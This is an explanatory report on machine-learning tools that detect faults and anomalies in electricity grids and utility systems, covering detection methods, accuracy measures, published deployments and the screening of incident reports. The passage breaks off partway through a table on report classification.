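# Machine learning for detecting incidents in electricity grids and corporate information systems: reliability and oversight

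## The systems being monitored and the tools that monitor them

Electricity companies use machine learning to detect grid faults from measurements, to sort the reports staff write when something goes wrong, and to monitor the computer systems that run the business. Machine learning software derives its rules from past data instead of having a programmer write them. How far a company can rely on such a tool depends on its data, its method, and what the company allows it to do.

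The transmission grid carries power at high voltage over long distances, from power stations to substations near the places that use it. Control room operators monitor the grid around the clock and order switching or other action. Their main source of information is SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the system that collects grid measurements every few seconds and sends commands to equipment. Some measurements are always wrong or missing, so a program called a state estimator uses the ones that arrive to compute the most likely voltages and flows across the whole grid.

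A faster instrument, the phasor measurement unit, records the size and angle of the voltage and current waves many times a second and stamps each record with the time. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a white paper from Idaho National Laboratory (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), gives example rates of 30 samples a second for phasor units and one every four seconds for SCADA. At those rates, a phasor unit produces 120 records for each SCADA reading, and a voltage swing that begins and ends between two SCADA readings may not appear in the SCADA data.

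The distribution network carries power at lower voltage from the substation to homes and businesses. It has far more equipment than the transmission grid but fewer sensors per mile of line, and for decades utilities often first learned of a local fault when a customer called. Smart meters have improved on this by recording each customer's consumption, typically at intervals of minutes to an hour, and many send a last message when the power fails. Vendors promise much finer data. In early 2025, a Utilidata executive told the trade publication Utility Dive that the company's platform inside smart meters reads raw data 32,000 times a second.

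The company's information systems include billing, e-mail, the software that tracks outages, and the telecommunications network that links substations to the control room. Engineers in a network operations centre monitor these systems, usually alongside a security team that looks for intruders. They use telemetry, which consists of the logs, performance figures and request traces that computer systems produce about themselves. These systems are only partly separate from the grid, since a broken telecommunications link can cut off the SCADA readings from a whole district. Staff on all these systems also write outage reports, shift logs, maintenance notes and trouble tickets, and much of what a company knows about its past failures exists only in that prose.

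### Anomalies, incidents and the path from sensor to action

An anomaly is a measurement or pattern that differs from what is expected under current conditions. An incident is an event that disrupts or threatens service or safety and that staff must handle. Suppose a crew takes a transmission line out of service for planned maintenance. Its power shifts to neighbouring lines, and one of them now carries 50% more than the load, weather and hour would suggest. That flow is an anomaly but not an incident, because the operators scheduled the work and checked beforehand that the neighbouring lines could carry the extra power, so they have nothing to handle. A detector without access to the maintenance schedule will probably flag the flow anyway.

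Incidents can also develop without any anomaly in the electrical data. A cracked utility pole, one of the examples in Power Magazine's *Empowering the Grid*, threatens service while the line's voltages and currents stay normal. Camera images may reveal the crack, but SCADA data will not show a problem until the pole falls.

Mistakes can arise in the steps between a measurement and an operator's decision. When a phasor unit records a sudden drop in voltage, for example, it sends the reading over a communications link to a data store. Software there discards impossible values, fills gaps and aligns the record with slower data from SCADA and weather stations. A model then scores how unusual or fault-like the pattern is. If the score passes a threshold, the tool raises an alert, which is a request for a person to investigate. An operator compares the alert with other displays, may telephone the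 substation, and decides whether to order switching.

Sensors can give wrong readings. Stewart and colleagues point out that a dip in voltage and frequency across the whole system is likely to be a real disturbance, whereas a dip at one sensor may be a bad measurement, so a tool that scores each sensor separately lacks the best evidence for telling them apart. Cleaning the data can also hide a fault, because software that fills a gap with a smooth line may draw it across the second in which the fault occurred. Frequency on a North American grid stays very close to 60 hertz, so a drop of 0.2 hertz is a major event, but a model will treat it as noise if its data are carelessly scaled.

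Later in the process, the live data may fall outside the range of the training data, so the model must extrapolate. Stewart and colleagues recommend a check that flags this. Even when the model's score is sound, the alert threshold may be badly set. The alert may also arrive too late, since a control room detector needs phasor data no more than a few seconds old. Finally, the operator may dismiss a real alert after a run of false ones. The operator may also accept a false alert because a machine produced it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

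An operator who sees only the final score cannot tell a broken sensor from a broken model. *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Technology in Power System Applications* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2024), a report from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, therefore treats interfaces that let people check a tool's output as essential. In practice, these interfaces need to show the underlying measurements next to the score.

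### Rules, learning and language models

Fixed rules are the oldest method. An engineer might set an alarm to sound whenever a voltage strays more than 5% from its nominal value. Anyone can read the rule, test it and explain why the alarm sounded. But a rule only detects dangers that somebody anticipated, and this one would miss a slow oscillation that stays within the limits.

In supervised learning, engineers label old recordings "fault" or "no fault", often with the help of logs from relays (the devices that trip circuit breakers), and an algorithm adjusts a model until its outputs match the labels. The model can be very good at recognising faults that resemble the labelled ones, but serious faults are rare. Stewart and colleagues give the example of a utility with only a dozen transformer failures on record, too few to train a model on data alone. Simulation can supply more examples,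 but simulated data are cleaner than real data and omit odd cases that nobody thought to simulate.

Unsupervised learning uses no labels. The algorithm builds a statistical description of the usual patterns and scores new data by their distance from it. This suits novel events, such as the faults caused by a squirrel or a physical attack that Stewart and colleagues mention. However, a high score shows only that the data are unusual, not why. Power flow diverted by planned maintenance can score as high as a fault.

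A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It can summarise documents, sort them or answer questions about them, which makes it well suited to written reports. CAISO, which operates most of California's grid, is piloting an assistant called Genie that extracts keywords from free-form outage reports and relates them to SCADA, map and weather data. Southern California Edison has given the engineers in its network operations centre a chatbot, Orca, which looks up passages in the company's telecommunications manuals and data and composes an answer from them. When such models fail, they typically produce fluent but false statements. Stewart and colleagues, who describe both systems, want strict validation of the chatbot's answers because an error in technical guidance could have serious consequences.

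Products often combine these methods. Genie, for example, uses a language model alongside conventional machine learning and fixed rules, so a buyer or regulator told only that it "uses AI" learns very little about how it is likely to fail.

### Counting right and wrong alerts

Four numbers describe how well the alerts match what actually happened, whatever the method. In an invented example, a company checks 10,000 cases, each ten minutes of data from one substation, and later establishes that 100 contained an incident.

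| | Alert | No alert | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incident | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Normal | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

- The base rate, how often real incidents occur among all the cases checked, is 100 out of 10,000, or 1%.
- Recall, the share of real incidents for which the tool raised an alert, is 90 out of 100, or 90%.
- The false-positive rate, the share of normal cases that the tool wrongly flags, is 198 out of 9,900, or 2%.
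- Precision, the share of alerts that turn out to be real, is 90 out of 288, or about 31%.

A vendor could truthfully advertise that its tool detects 90% of incidents and wrongly flags only 2% of normal cases, yet more than two in three alerts would be false if normal cases outnumber incidents by 99 to 1. Precision, the share of alerts that are real, also depends on what the company counts as real. If it counts any genuine anomaly, including maintenance flows, precision rises with no change to the tool, so a precision figure is nearly useless without that definition.

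### Informing, recommending and acting

The effect of a monitoring tool's output depends on whether the tool informs, recommends or acts. A tool that informs gives a person facts or a score, and the person works out what to do. Orca does this when an engineer asks about a network device. A tool that recommends proposes an action for a person to accept or reject. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of most of the Texas grid, describes decision support that gives operators real-time recommendations at critical moments. A tool that acts sends the command without waiting for anyone. For example, a utility in an area prone to wildfires can connect a fire-risk model to controls that cut power to a line.

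Protective relays on the grid have long opened breakers automatically on fixed settings, within a fraction of a second, because no person could respond in time. Machine learning differs in that such actions would depend on a model whose rules were not written by engineers.

A model's role matters at least as much as its algorithm, since a company can display the model's score on a screen or use it to operate a breaker. Stewart and colleagues ranked uses by how bad the outcome would be if an attack or a flaw corrupted the model. Predictive maintenance ranked lowest, fault location moderate to high, and autonomous grid control highest. They also rated how serious it would be to go without AI, which was high for fault detection but only moderate for autonomous control. Together, the two rankings support using AI to find faults and leaving the switching to people. Both rankings are the judgement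 of four specialists, not measurements, and Stewart and colleagues warn in their white paper that severity depends on how a utility builds the tool into its work.

In real deployments, these roles can overlap. Entergy Louisiana's system uses smart meter data to recommend which distribution transformers crews should replace before they fail. According to Stewart and colleagues, it also acts on its own by rerouting power automatically. They report that it has prevented 536 outages, but this figure comes from the trade press and calls for caution because it must rest on an estimate of what would otherwise have failed. A recommendation can also become an action in practice when the operator has only seconds to accept it and no time to check it.

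### How widely utilities use these tools

In *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks*, Cremer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 110 experts on where and how machine learning could advance the tools for running and planning the grid. They concluded that grid operators would have to change how they do research and development before such tools could advance quickly and safely.

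Many large companies were using such tools by 2026. In April of that year, the consultancy Deloitte surveyed one respondent at each of 60 investor-owned utilities in the United States. All 60 utilities were piloting or deploying traditional machine learning. 68% were piloting or deploying generative AI, which produces text or images, and 38% were doing so with agentic AI, which plans and carries out tasks with little human direction. Early fault detection and equipment condition monitoring were among the most widely deployed uses. Deployment rates for infrastructure maintenance ranged from 35% to 52%, or roughly 21 to 31 of the companies.

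Deloitte's headline figures, including the 100%, count pilots as well as working systems, so the companies may not all rely on machine learning daily. The sample also excludes cooperatives and municipal utilities, many of which are small, and Deloitte sells advice to the industry it surveyed. Still, a third to a half of the companies reported having maintenance tools in deployment, which suggests that the technology is no longer experimental.

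S&P Global, a data and analytics firm, found a different order from the consultancy's when it asked energy and utility companies which kinds of AI they had "fully integrated" across the organisation. Generative AI led with 35%, ahead of agentic AI at 27% and pattern recognition at 23%. The wording of the question may explain much of this result, because a fault detector used by one department might never count as integrated across the organisation, while a writing assistant can be used by every employee.

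Statements of intent are weaker evidence still. National Grid Partners, the investment arm of the utility National Grid, surveyed 166 industry leaders in 2025, and Enlit World reported that 96% of them called AI a strategic focus. From the same survey, Utility Dive reported that 42% planned targeted deployments over the next two years, while Power Magazine reported that 42% were still in the exploratory or early stages. Both figures may describe the same answer, but they give different impressions of how far the industry has progressed.

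None of these surveys separates tools that inform staff from tools that act on their own. The analyst firm Verdantix addresses this distinction in its *Market Insight* on grid operations, which finds that adoption is accelerating where AI supports staff in forecasting, equipment monitoring and planning, but is still limited in real-time autonomous control. Part of the reason is practical. The International Energy Agency's *AI for energy optimisation and innovation* lists poor access to data, missing skills, limited digital infrastructure and unfavourable regulation among the barriers. Yingchen Zhang of Utilidata told Utility Dive that the algorithms already produce usable suggestions, but utilities lack the equipment and communications to carry them out.

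## Detecting abnormal conditions from grid measurements

A detector for numerical grid data gives each new set of readings a score, and the methods differ mainly in what they compare the readings with. A fixed-limit detector compares each reading with a number an engineer chose. A state estimator compares it with the value implied by the other measurements and the laws of physics. A supervised classifier learns from labelled examples of past faults, and an autoencoder, a type of neural network, learns the patterns of normal operation.

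The right comparison depends on how the abnormal condition appears in the data. *From Benchmarks to Production* (Vautier, Caron and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three forms in the records of EDF, France's leading electricity producer. A global anomaly is a single value far outside the rest of the series. A contextual anomaly is a value that would be ordinary elsewhere in the series but does not fit the values around it. A collective anomaly is a run of values that would each look normal alone but are abnormal together, such as six hours of readings at exactly 212.4 MW from a frozen meter.

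Contextual anomalies cause most of the difficulty. Suppose a line carries power from a group of solar farms to a city. A flow of 300 MW is routine at noon, but at midnight it means the meter is wrong or power is reaching the line from somewhere else. An engineer could catch this case by setting a limit for each hour. But the normal flow also depends on cloud, season, demand, maintenance and the output of other power stations, and nobody can set a limit for every combination.

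### Fixed limits and simple statistics

A fixed limit needs no training data, only knowledge of what the equipment can withstand. It works best where the danger depends on one quantity. Enedis, which runs most of the French distribution network, has programmed its Linky smart meters to disconnect a customer when the voltage exceeds 270 volts, against a nominal 230. A voltage that high can damage appliances at any time of day, so the rule needs no context. The meter reconnects the supply automatically after five minutes, once the voltage has settled. *Smart Meters and Dedicated Metering Devices*, a case description from E.DSO, the association of European distribution companies, attributes an eightfold fall in compensation claims between 2015 and 2022 to the feature.

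Engineers can also combine limits. The Portuguese distribution company E-REDES does this to find failing connections in the neutral, the wire that completes the circuit back to the transformer. When a neutral connection loosens, the voltage can rise for some customers on a circuit and fall for others. E.DSO's *reCONNECT* (2024) describes a rule that flags every circuit on which meters send both high-voltage and low-voltage alarms within the same ten-minute interval. Either alarm alone could have many causes, but the two together point to a loose neutral. The rule depends on an accurate record of which meter belongs to which circuit, and it will miss a loose neutral that has not yet pushed any voltage past an alarm limit.

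Limits on individual readings also miss events that spread across several places. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) deals with data centres whose power demand rises and falls in step. Three substations may each stay within their limits while their combined swing causes a problem for the grid. The proposed method calculates the covariance of the substations' loads, which measures how far they move together, and condenses it into a severity index. It then keeps a running total of departures from normal and raises an alarm when the total grows too large. The method uses existing SCADA readings and needs no labelled data. In tests on a real-time grid simulator, it missed some of the shortest episodes because the covariance is averaged over a time window and a brief event barely changes it. The method has not yet been tested on field records.

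An ERCOT team that checks prices in the real-time electricity market traced most abnormal prices to wrong input data for the dispatch program, which calculates how much each power station should produce. The team currently uses a rule-based model to find these cases. In its August 2025 white paper, ERCOT calls the process slow and prone to error, and acknowledges that some problems could go undetected for more than six months.

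The replacement that ERCOT is developing examines the input data as well as the prices. Two of its components are ordinary statistics, the z-score and Grubbs's test. A z-score is a value's distance from the average, divided by the standard deviation. If prices average $40 with a standard deviation of $15, a price of $100 has a z-score of 4. Grubbs's test checks whether chance could plausibly have produced the most extreme value in a sample. Neither test can distinguish an erroneous $100 from a correct one on a hot evening when supply is short, which is a reason to examine the input data too. ERCOT adds several learned models, including logistic regression, boosted decision trees and neural networks for sequences. It reports faster detection and diagnosis in early results but gives no precision, recall or count of cases, so the white paper provides stronger evidence that the old rules fail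 than that the new tool works.

### Residuals from the state estimator

Control rooms already own a detector that takes physical context into account. Once the state estimator has run, engineers can check how far each measurement lies from its estimate. The score, called a normalised residual, is

r = (measured value − estimated value) / expected error

where the expected error is the size of difference that ordinary measurement noise would produce. Engineers often treat a score beyond 3 in either direction as a sign of bad data.

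For example, one line brings 100 MW into a substation, and two others carry away 60 MW and 40 MW. The meter on the last line becomes faulty and reads 55 MW, so the readings show 100 MW entering and 115 MW leaving, which is impossible. If the three meters are equally accurate, the estimator spreads the 15 MW discrepancy evenly, giving estimates of 105 MW in and 55 and 50 MW out. Each measurement is then 5 MW from its estimate. If the expected error is 1 MW, all three scores have a size of 5, so the engineer can tell that something is wrong but not which meter is faulty. Further measurements, for example at the far ends of the lines, would identify the faulty meter.

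The method therefore needs redundancy, meaning more measurements than the minimum required to calculate the grid's state. If a reading can't be checked against other measurements, the estimate equals the reading and the residual is zero, even if the reading is wrong. The method also needs a correct model of which lines and switches are connected, but it doesn't need historical data or labelled faults.

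The residual test also misses errors that are consistent with one another. Suppose an attacker changes the same substation's incoming reading to 115 MW as well as the outgoing one to 55 MW. The flows balance again and every residual is zero. *Detection of False Data Injection Attacks Using the Autoencoder Approach* (Wang, Tindemans and colleagues, 2020) starts from this weakness. Real events can also pass the test. If a power station trips and every meter reports the consequences correctly, the residuals stay small because they measure only whether the readings are consistent.

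Sometimes the estimator yields no residuals. *Anomaly Detection in Power Grids via Context-Agnostic Learning* (2024) describes a case from the lessons-learned files of NERC, the North American reliability body, in which a transmission operator's estimator diverged, meaning that its calculation never settled on an answer. The operator later traced this to wrong power readings. Software can fill in missing readings. *Accurate Data-Based State Estimation from Power Loads Inference in Electric Power Grids* (2026) uses linear regression to infer unknown loads from known ones, in a test that included real data from the Swiss transmission grid, and finds that errors in the inferred loads shrink when carried through to the line flows. But an inferred load cannot reveal an error in the other readings, because it is calculated from them.

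### Supervised classifiers

A supervised classifier can recognise a fault that leaves every reading consistent, as long as its training data contain enough faults of that type. Phasor units supply suitable detail, because disturbances differ in how they develop over time. A short circuit lowers the voltage within a fraction of a second, while the loss of a large power station lowers the frequency over several seconds.

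Engineers often have to simulate training examples. The PSRC working group report *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (2023) describes one such classifier in its section on detecting relay misoperations from field data. Its developers trained it on 3,495 simulated events of seven types, then tested it on 81 actual events. The actual events were faults and losses of generation, so the test covered only two of the seven types. The sample was also small. Even if a classifier identified all 81 events correctly, its true error rate could be as high as about 3.6%, at the 95% confidence level.

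The developers ran a second test entirely on simulated events, using ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the 3,495 events into ten parts, trained the classifier on nine and tested it on the tenth, and rotated until each part had served as the test. This uses the data efficiently, but it measures how well the classifier recognises events from the simulator that produced its training data. For a company deciding whether to trust the classifier on its own grid, the 81 real events are better evidence than the thousands of simulated ones.

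A classifier's main weakness is faults outside its categories. A model with seven categories will usually assign an eighth kind of event to whichever of the seven it most resembles, sometimes with high confidence. Idaho National Laboratory notes a related problem in *SI-Assisted Fault Detection*, a technology profile updated in February 2026 ("SI" stands for artificial intelligence). One general model tends to be inaccurate, so utilities will often need several specialised models and a first step that selects one. An error in that step sends the data to the wrong model. Each model may also need retraining when the grid changes, for example when solar panels are added to a feeder that had no generation before.

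INL rates the technology's readiness at level 7 on a nine-level scale, based on laboratory demonstrations, pilot projects and systems that utilities built themselves. It considers learned detectors more promising for identifying a fault's type than for locating it, which often requires detailed waveform recordings from several places. Southern California Edison's AWARE system combines machine learning with physical models to find subtle waveform irregularities before equipment fails. INL expects such tools to only monitor the grid at first, while conventional relays continue to handle severe faults.

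### Autoencoders

An autoencoder needs no fault labels. Engineers train it on data from normal operation, and it learns to compress each set of readings into a few numbers and rebuild the original from them. *Physics-Informed Convolutional Autoencoder for Cyber Anomaly Detection in Power Distribution Grids* (2023) calls the compressed stage the bottleneck. Because the bottleneck is too narrow to hold every detail, the network has to exploit regularities in the training data, and data that break those regularities come out distorted. The anomaly score is the squared difference between input and reconstruction, added up over all the readings:

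score = (x₁ − x̂₁)² + (x₂ − x̂₂)² + …

where x is a reading and x̂ its reconstruction.

In the simplest case, an autoencoder monitors two parallel lines that always share their load equally, and its bottleneck holds one number. The network can store the average flow and output it for both lines. If both carry 50 MW, the reconstruction is perfect and the score, the sum of the squared errors, is 0. If one carries 80 MW and the other 20 MW, the network still outputs 50 MW for each, and the score is 30² + 30² = 1,800. Fixed limits on each line could miss this imbalance, because both 80 and 20 MW may lie well within the usual range. If both lines carry 150 MW, more than they can safely carry, the reconstruction is again perfect and the score is 0. The autoencoder therefore detects a change in the relationship between the lines but misses an overload that preserves it, which a simple fixed limit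 would catch. Real autoencoders have many layers and do not extrapolate so neatly, but a low score still does not prove that the grid is operating safely.

Physical knowledge can make the relationships between measurements more precise. The 2023 autoencoder for distribution grids uses phasor measurements of voltage, current and their angles, along with active and reactive power. For a single phase, active power equals voltage times current times the cosine of the angle between them, so an attacker who alters only the power reading makes the readings inconsistent with this equation. The autoencoder has such relationships built in, so it does not have to learn them all from data.

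The choice of measurement matters as much as the choice of neural network. *Innovations Autoencoder and its Application in One-class Anomalous Sequence Detection* (2021) used voltage waveforms sampled 50,000 times a second at a 20,000-volt substation on a Swiss university campus. A battery connected there injected up to 500 kW to imitate anomalies. The normal and abnormal waveforms looked almost identical because grid equipment holds voltage and frequency steady. They differed only in fine ripples known as high-order harmonics, which SCADA readings taken every few seconds would not capture. A current or power meter might have shown the same injection clearly.

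Training on normal data alone avoids the shortage of fault examples, but someone must still check that the data are normal. If an intermittent fault was present throughout the training period, the network will learn to reconstruct it. Two unsupervised models may also flag different anomalies, and without confirmed faults nobody can tell which model is right. *Silent Signals*, a thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, applied an autoencoder and another unsupervised network to long-term power-quality data and found limited agreement between them on specific anomalies.

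Labels improve accuracy when they are available. Moore (2026), in *Anomaly Detection in IEC-61850 GOOSE Networks*, compared a supervised random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, with four autoencoders. The task was to detect intrusions from messages between substation devices, not from grid measurements. The forest reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, of 0.95, compared with 0.87 for the best-balanced autoencoder. But the forest took 21.8 milliseconds per prediction, while the application allowed 4 and this autoencoder took 1.1. The forest's delay would not matter for a control room display. All five models did worse on data from a second source.

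### Nine algorithms on three national grids

Studies of single methods seldom show which one to choose, because each uses its own data. In *Anomaly Detection with Machine Learning Algorithms in Large-Scale Power Grids*, Gillioz, Dubuis and colleagues (2026) tested nine algorithms on the same task. They used models of three transmission grids: Switzerland, with 36 generators and 163 points of consumption; Spain, with 61 and 908; and Germany, with 101 and 560. For each grid they had 20 years of synthetic hourly data, or 174,720 hours. The loads follow realistic daily, weekly and seasonal patterns, and an optimisation program calculated how much each power station would produce to meet them.

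The team selected 33 power stations and trained a separate model for each. Nineteen were hydroelectric stations, whose output is hard to predict because operators can raise or lower it at will. The others burned gas or coal. The team left out nuclear stations, whose output barely changes.

To create anomalies, they altered the reported output in 10% of the hours, replacing it with full power if the station was producing less than half its maximum and with zero if it was producing more than half. A 200 MW station running at 60 MW would appear to run at 200 MW, and one running at 150 MW would appear to have stopped. Both 0 and 200 MW are ordinary outputs for such a station, so these anomalies are contextual. The false readings simulate an attacker sending wrong data to the grid operator, though a malfunction could produce the same numbers.

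Seven of the algorithms were supervised classifiers, trained on the labelled hours. The team held back a random 20% of the hours for testing and scored the results with

F2 = 5TP / (5TP + 4FN + FP)

where TP is the number of anomalies detected, FN the number missed and FP the number of false alerts. A missed anomaly costs as much as four false alerts, which reflects the team's view that an operator must detect every attack.

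| Classifier | How it works | Training time per station | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive Bayes | Assumes that each input follows a bell curve | 3 seconds | Poor, as expected of a baseline |
| Nearest neighbours | Copies the label of the most similar past hours | 11.6 minutes | Worst of all |
| Support vector machine | Draws a boundary between the two classes | 16 seconds | Well below the leaders |
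| Random forest | Takes a vote among many decision trees | 2.8 minutes | Below the leaders |
| Boosted trees | Adds trees that correct earlier errors | 86 minutes | Among the best three |
| Multi-layer perceptron | Small neural network | 7.3 minutes | Among the best three |
| LSTM | Neural network for sequences | Not comparable (different hardware) | Among the best three |

The times are for the Swiss grid on an ordinary laptop. The three best models had similar F2 scores but made different errors. The LSTM missed fewer than 5% of the anomalies, but up to 12% of its alerts were false. The perceptron and the boosted trees missed more anomalies, but typically fewer than 5% of their alerts were false. Results were best in Switzerland, nearly as good in Germany and more variable in Spain, perhaps because Spanish generators are few and far apart, which makes each one's neighbours less informative.

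Gillioz and colleagues attribute the failure of the older methods to the contextual nature of the anomalies. The false readings lie well inside the range of normal grid conditions, and when the team plotted normal and altered hours on simple measures, the two groups mostly overlapped. This severely weakens nearest neighbours, which measures similarity by overall distance. An altered hour differs from the true one in a single number among dozens, so the hour most similar to it may well be a normal one. The algorithm did best when it used only one neighbour, and the team interprets this as a sign that it could not generalise. Support vector machines had detected false data successfully in earlier work on a smaller test grid, but they also had difficulty separating the overlapping groups. A neural network can learn how one station's output depends on the others and check the station's reading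 against that relationship.

Boosted trees did as well as the other leading methods. The team describes the results as a victory for neural networks, but it wrongly counts boosted trees among them. The results better support the broader conclusion that a method has to model interactions among many inputs. Training time is the only reason here for a company that already maintains boosted trees to replace them.

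### Detection without labels, and several anomalies at once

The other two algorithms, a perceptron and an LSTM, were trained to predict a station's output rather than to recognise attacks. They based each prediction on the station's own recent output and the current output of the other stations, and the detector raised an alert when the reported value was too far from the prediction. Their typical error was 6% to 7% of the station's maximum output, ranging from 2% to 16%. Their F2 scores were close to those of the best classifiers. This is a strong result because such a detector can in principle respond to any large departure, including types that nobody has labelled. However, the team still used the labelled artificial anomalies to set the alert threshold, choosing it for departures of at least 50 MW. A utility without confirmed anomalies would have to set the threshold some other way.

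Tests on the Swissgrid model showed that the detector needs little data. Adding one previous hour of the station's output cut the average error from about 20% to under 10%, and going beyond 24 hours brought almost no further gain. Adding consumption data or the history of the other stations did not help. The team suspects that extra inputs obscure the useful ones. They recommend using one day of the station's own history plus the current output of the others, which for Switzerland comes to 59 numbers, compared with 899 if every station's history were included.

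Because the model relies on other stations for context, several false readings at once could corrupt that context too. To test this, the team falsified readings from one, two or three other Swiss stations at the same time, in every possible combination (35, 595 and 6,545 respectively), without retraining the unsupervised perceptron. The average F2 score barely changed, because many stations have little influence on the prediction and random errors tend to cancel. But when the team chose the most damaging stations to falsify, each additional one multiplied the frequency of large prediction errors by about 1.5, though these errors remained rare. To exploit this, an attacker would need detailed knowledge of the grid and access to particular stations.

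The artificial anomalies test only large, sudden errors that follow accurate readings. Each one shifts the reading by at least half the station's maximum, which is 100 MW or more for a 200 MW station. The typical prediction error is about 13 MW, and the experiment does not show whether the method would detect a meter that reads 10 MW too high. If a meter stuck at a false value for six hours, its errors would affect later predictions, and a slow calibration error might never produce a jump. The synthetic data also contain no missing readings or mislabelled switches, and real plant operators do not follow an optimisation program exactly.

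Anomalies were also far more common in the experiment than an operator would see in a control room. A detector with 95% recall and 95% precision when one hour in ten is anomalous wrongly flags about 0.56% of normal hours. If only one hour in a thousand is anomalous, and recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same, precision falls to about 15%. The experiment is therefore good evidence about which algorithms to try first, but it is weak evidence about how many of their alerts would be correct in operation.

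### Choosing a detector for daily use

Vautier and colleagues faced a similar choice at EDF and decided against most deep learning. Each day, EDF forecasts how its power stations and storage will operate the next day. Each forecast is a series of 48 half-hourly values, and there are far too many series for EDF's experts to read. The detector has to run quickly on ordinary processors, produce explanations that the experts can follow, and cope with gaps in the data, which may themselves indicate a problem.

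The resulting system, TAMIS, reduces each daily series to a set of descriptive features and compares them with three years of history. Experts can then see which feature was unusual, which they can't tell from an autoencoder's total score alone. TAMIS scores each series from 0 to 1 and emails the highest-ranked cases to the experts each day. Vautier and colleagues report that, on labelled data from EDF's operations, it struck a better balance between accuracy and the computation required than the methods they compared it with. Ranking keeps the experts' workload steady, but they may receive harmless cases on a calm day, and on a bad day a real problem may rank too low to be sent.

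Gillioz and colleagues' result is consistent with this decision. Their best algorithms used a few dozen inputs of one kind and a separate model for each station. EDF's series range from reservoir levels to turbine states, and no algorithm performed best across such varied data in recent benchmarks that Vautier and colleagues cite. A company can reasonably keep fixed limits for physical dangers and residuals for inconsistent measurements, and add a learned detector for the contextual anomalies that both miss. It should then count the confirmed problems that only the learned detector found.

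### CartoLine and the share of faults it finds

Enedis has published the most detailed figures for a machine-learning detector in everyday use on a distribution network. Its CartoLine tool analyses events that smart meters record, mainly voltage spikes, periods of high or low voltage, and power cuts. A loose connection or a worn cable can produce such events for days or weeks before it fails. The model combines these events with the network map and the incident history. According to E.DSO's *Cartoline* (2025), the application groups related events into reports, and the model ranks the reports by urgency. An operations manager decides what to do and then gives feedback on each case, which Enedis uses to improve the model.

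*Enedis* (2026), a case study from Eurelectric, the European electricity industry's association, reports that the application processed about 2 billion voltage spikes, 150 million high-voltage swings, 800 million low-voltage swings and 300 million power cuts in two years. No team could sort that many events by hand. With the application's help, staff addressed more than 3,000 cases over two years, or roughly one for every million events.

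Enedis also reports that field checks confirmed more than 95% of the suspected anomalies, and that an outage followed more than half of the priority recommendations within 15 days. Neither source describes an independent check of these figures. E.DSO's June 2025 account already includes the 3,000 cases, so Eurelectric's account, published a year later, may not reflect another year of experience.

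The 95% figure measures precision, not recall, which also depends on the faults that CartoLine never flagged. If the 95% applies to exactly 3,000 cases, the tool found 2,850 real faults. The totals in the first column below are illustrative.

| Real faults on the network (illustrative) | Faults found | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3,000 | 2,850 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 2,850 | 28.5% |
| 28,500 | 2,850 | 10% |

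Precision is 95% in every row. The last row matches an older claim by ISGAN (2023), an international network on smart grids, which stated in a flyer for its 2023 awards that CartoLine predicts 10% of low-voltage incidents due to natural wear, about three weeks before they occur. That is close to a recall figure, although it covers only wear and may no longer hold. According to the flyer, Enedis's experts confirmed more than 99% of predictions. An expert's agreement is a weaker test than a crew finding the damage, and the later field figure is lower. CartoLine won an award that year, but this does not confirm the detection figures, since ISGAN's *Award Winners 2023* lists the jury's criteria as impact, economic rationale, potential for replication, innovation and other benefits.

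A tool that finds one wear fault in ten can still be very useful if its reports are nearly always correct. Each confirmed case lets a crew plan a repair before a customer calls to report a fault, and few visits are wasted. But it would be dangerous to treat the absence of a report as a sign that a circuit is sound. At 10% recall, nine in ten wear incidents would occur without warning, so 95% precision would not make it safe for Enedis to cut its routine inspections.

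Precision may also look better than it is if managers investigate only the reports they find convincing, because the share of reports confirmed would then reflect the managers' judgement as well as the tool's performance. Checking a random sample of low-ranked reports in the field would separate the two.

A company that acted faster on good recommendations would report a lower outage percentage, because a circuit repaired within 15 days does not go on to lose power. The percentage also needs to be compared with the rate for similar circuits that CartoLine did not flag. If one in a hundred of those lost power within 15 days, a rate above 50% would show that the ranking identifies circuits that are much more likely to fail.

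Enedis could estimate recall from records that any distribution company keeps. It would count how many of the low-voltage outages caused by wear in one region over a year, including those that customers reported, had a CartoLine report beforehand. It would also add repairs that prevented an outage to both the faults found and the total. Running a simple rule such as E-REDES's on the same meter data would show how many of the faults found required machine learning to detect.

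## Classifying and summarising incident reports

Many problems at an electricity company never appear in its measurements. Staff report them in writing, and someone has to decide how serious each one is, who should deal with it and whether it has happened before. Nuclear power stations do this for every problem that anyone on site notices.

Employees at each US nuclear plant file condition reports through a corrective action program. Idaho National Laboratory's *Models For Automated Screening Of Condition Report* describes filing them as both a responsibility and an opportunity, which helps explain their number. *CAP Intelligent Advisor* (2023), from the nuclear industry's trade association, NEI, says that a typical plant may receive 10,000 or more a year, on anything from a cracked sidewalk to a potentially unsafe operating condition. Most are not about incidents, but plants screen all of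 them to find the few that matter.

The screeners first decide whether a report describes a "condition adverse to quality", meaning a defect or departure from requirements that could affect, among other things, safety or plant operations. They also set a severity level, choose a department to handle the problem and order the first repairs or investigations. EPRI's *Automating Corrective Action Programs in the Nuclear Industry* (2022), a guide from the electricity industry's research institute, describes a plant where five or six people met four times a week to do this, with input from 20 to 30 others. The plant spent $1.01 million a year screening about 9,000 reports, or roughly $112 per report.

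### From a written note to a decision

Software can help at several steps. The table compares keyword rules that look for chosen words, classifiers trained on labelled reports, and large language models.

| Step | Keyword rules | Trained classifier | Large language model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean the text | Expand known abbreviations | Tolerates variations that occur in its examples | Copes with most misspellings, but may change facts when rewriting |
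| Remove duplicates | Match equipment number and date | Scores how similar two reports are | Can match accounts in different words, at a higher cost per pair |
| Assign category and severity | Misfire when a word has a harmless context | Good with many consistent examples, weak on rare classes | Needs few examples, but still needs testing on labelled reports |
| Route to a department | Work if each item has one fixed owner | Learns past assignments, including wrong ones | Needs a current list of responsibilities |
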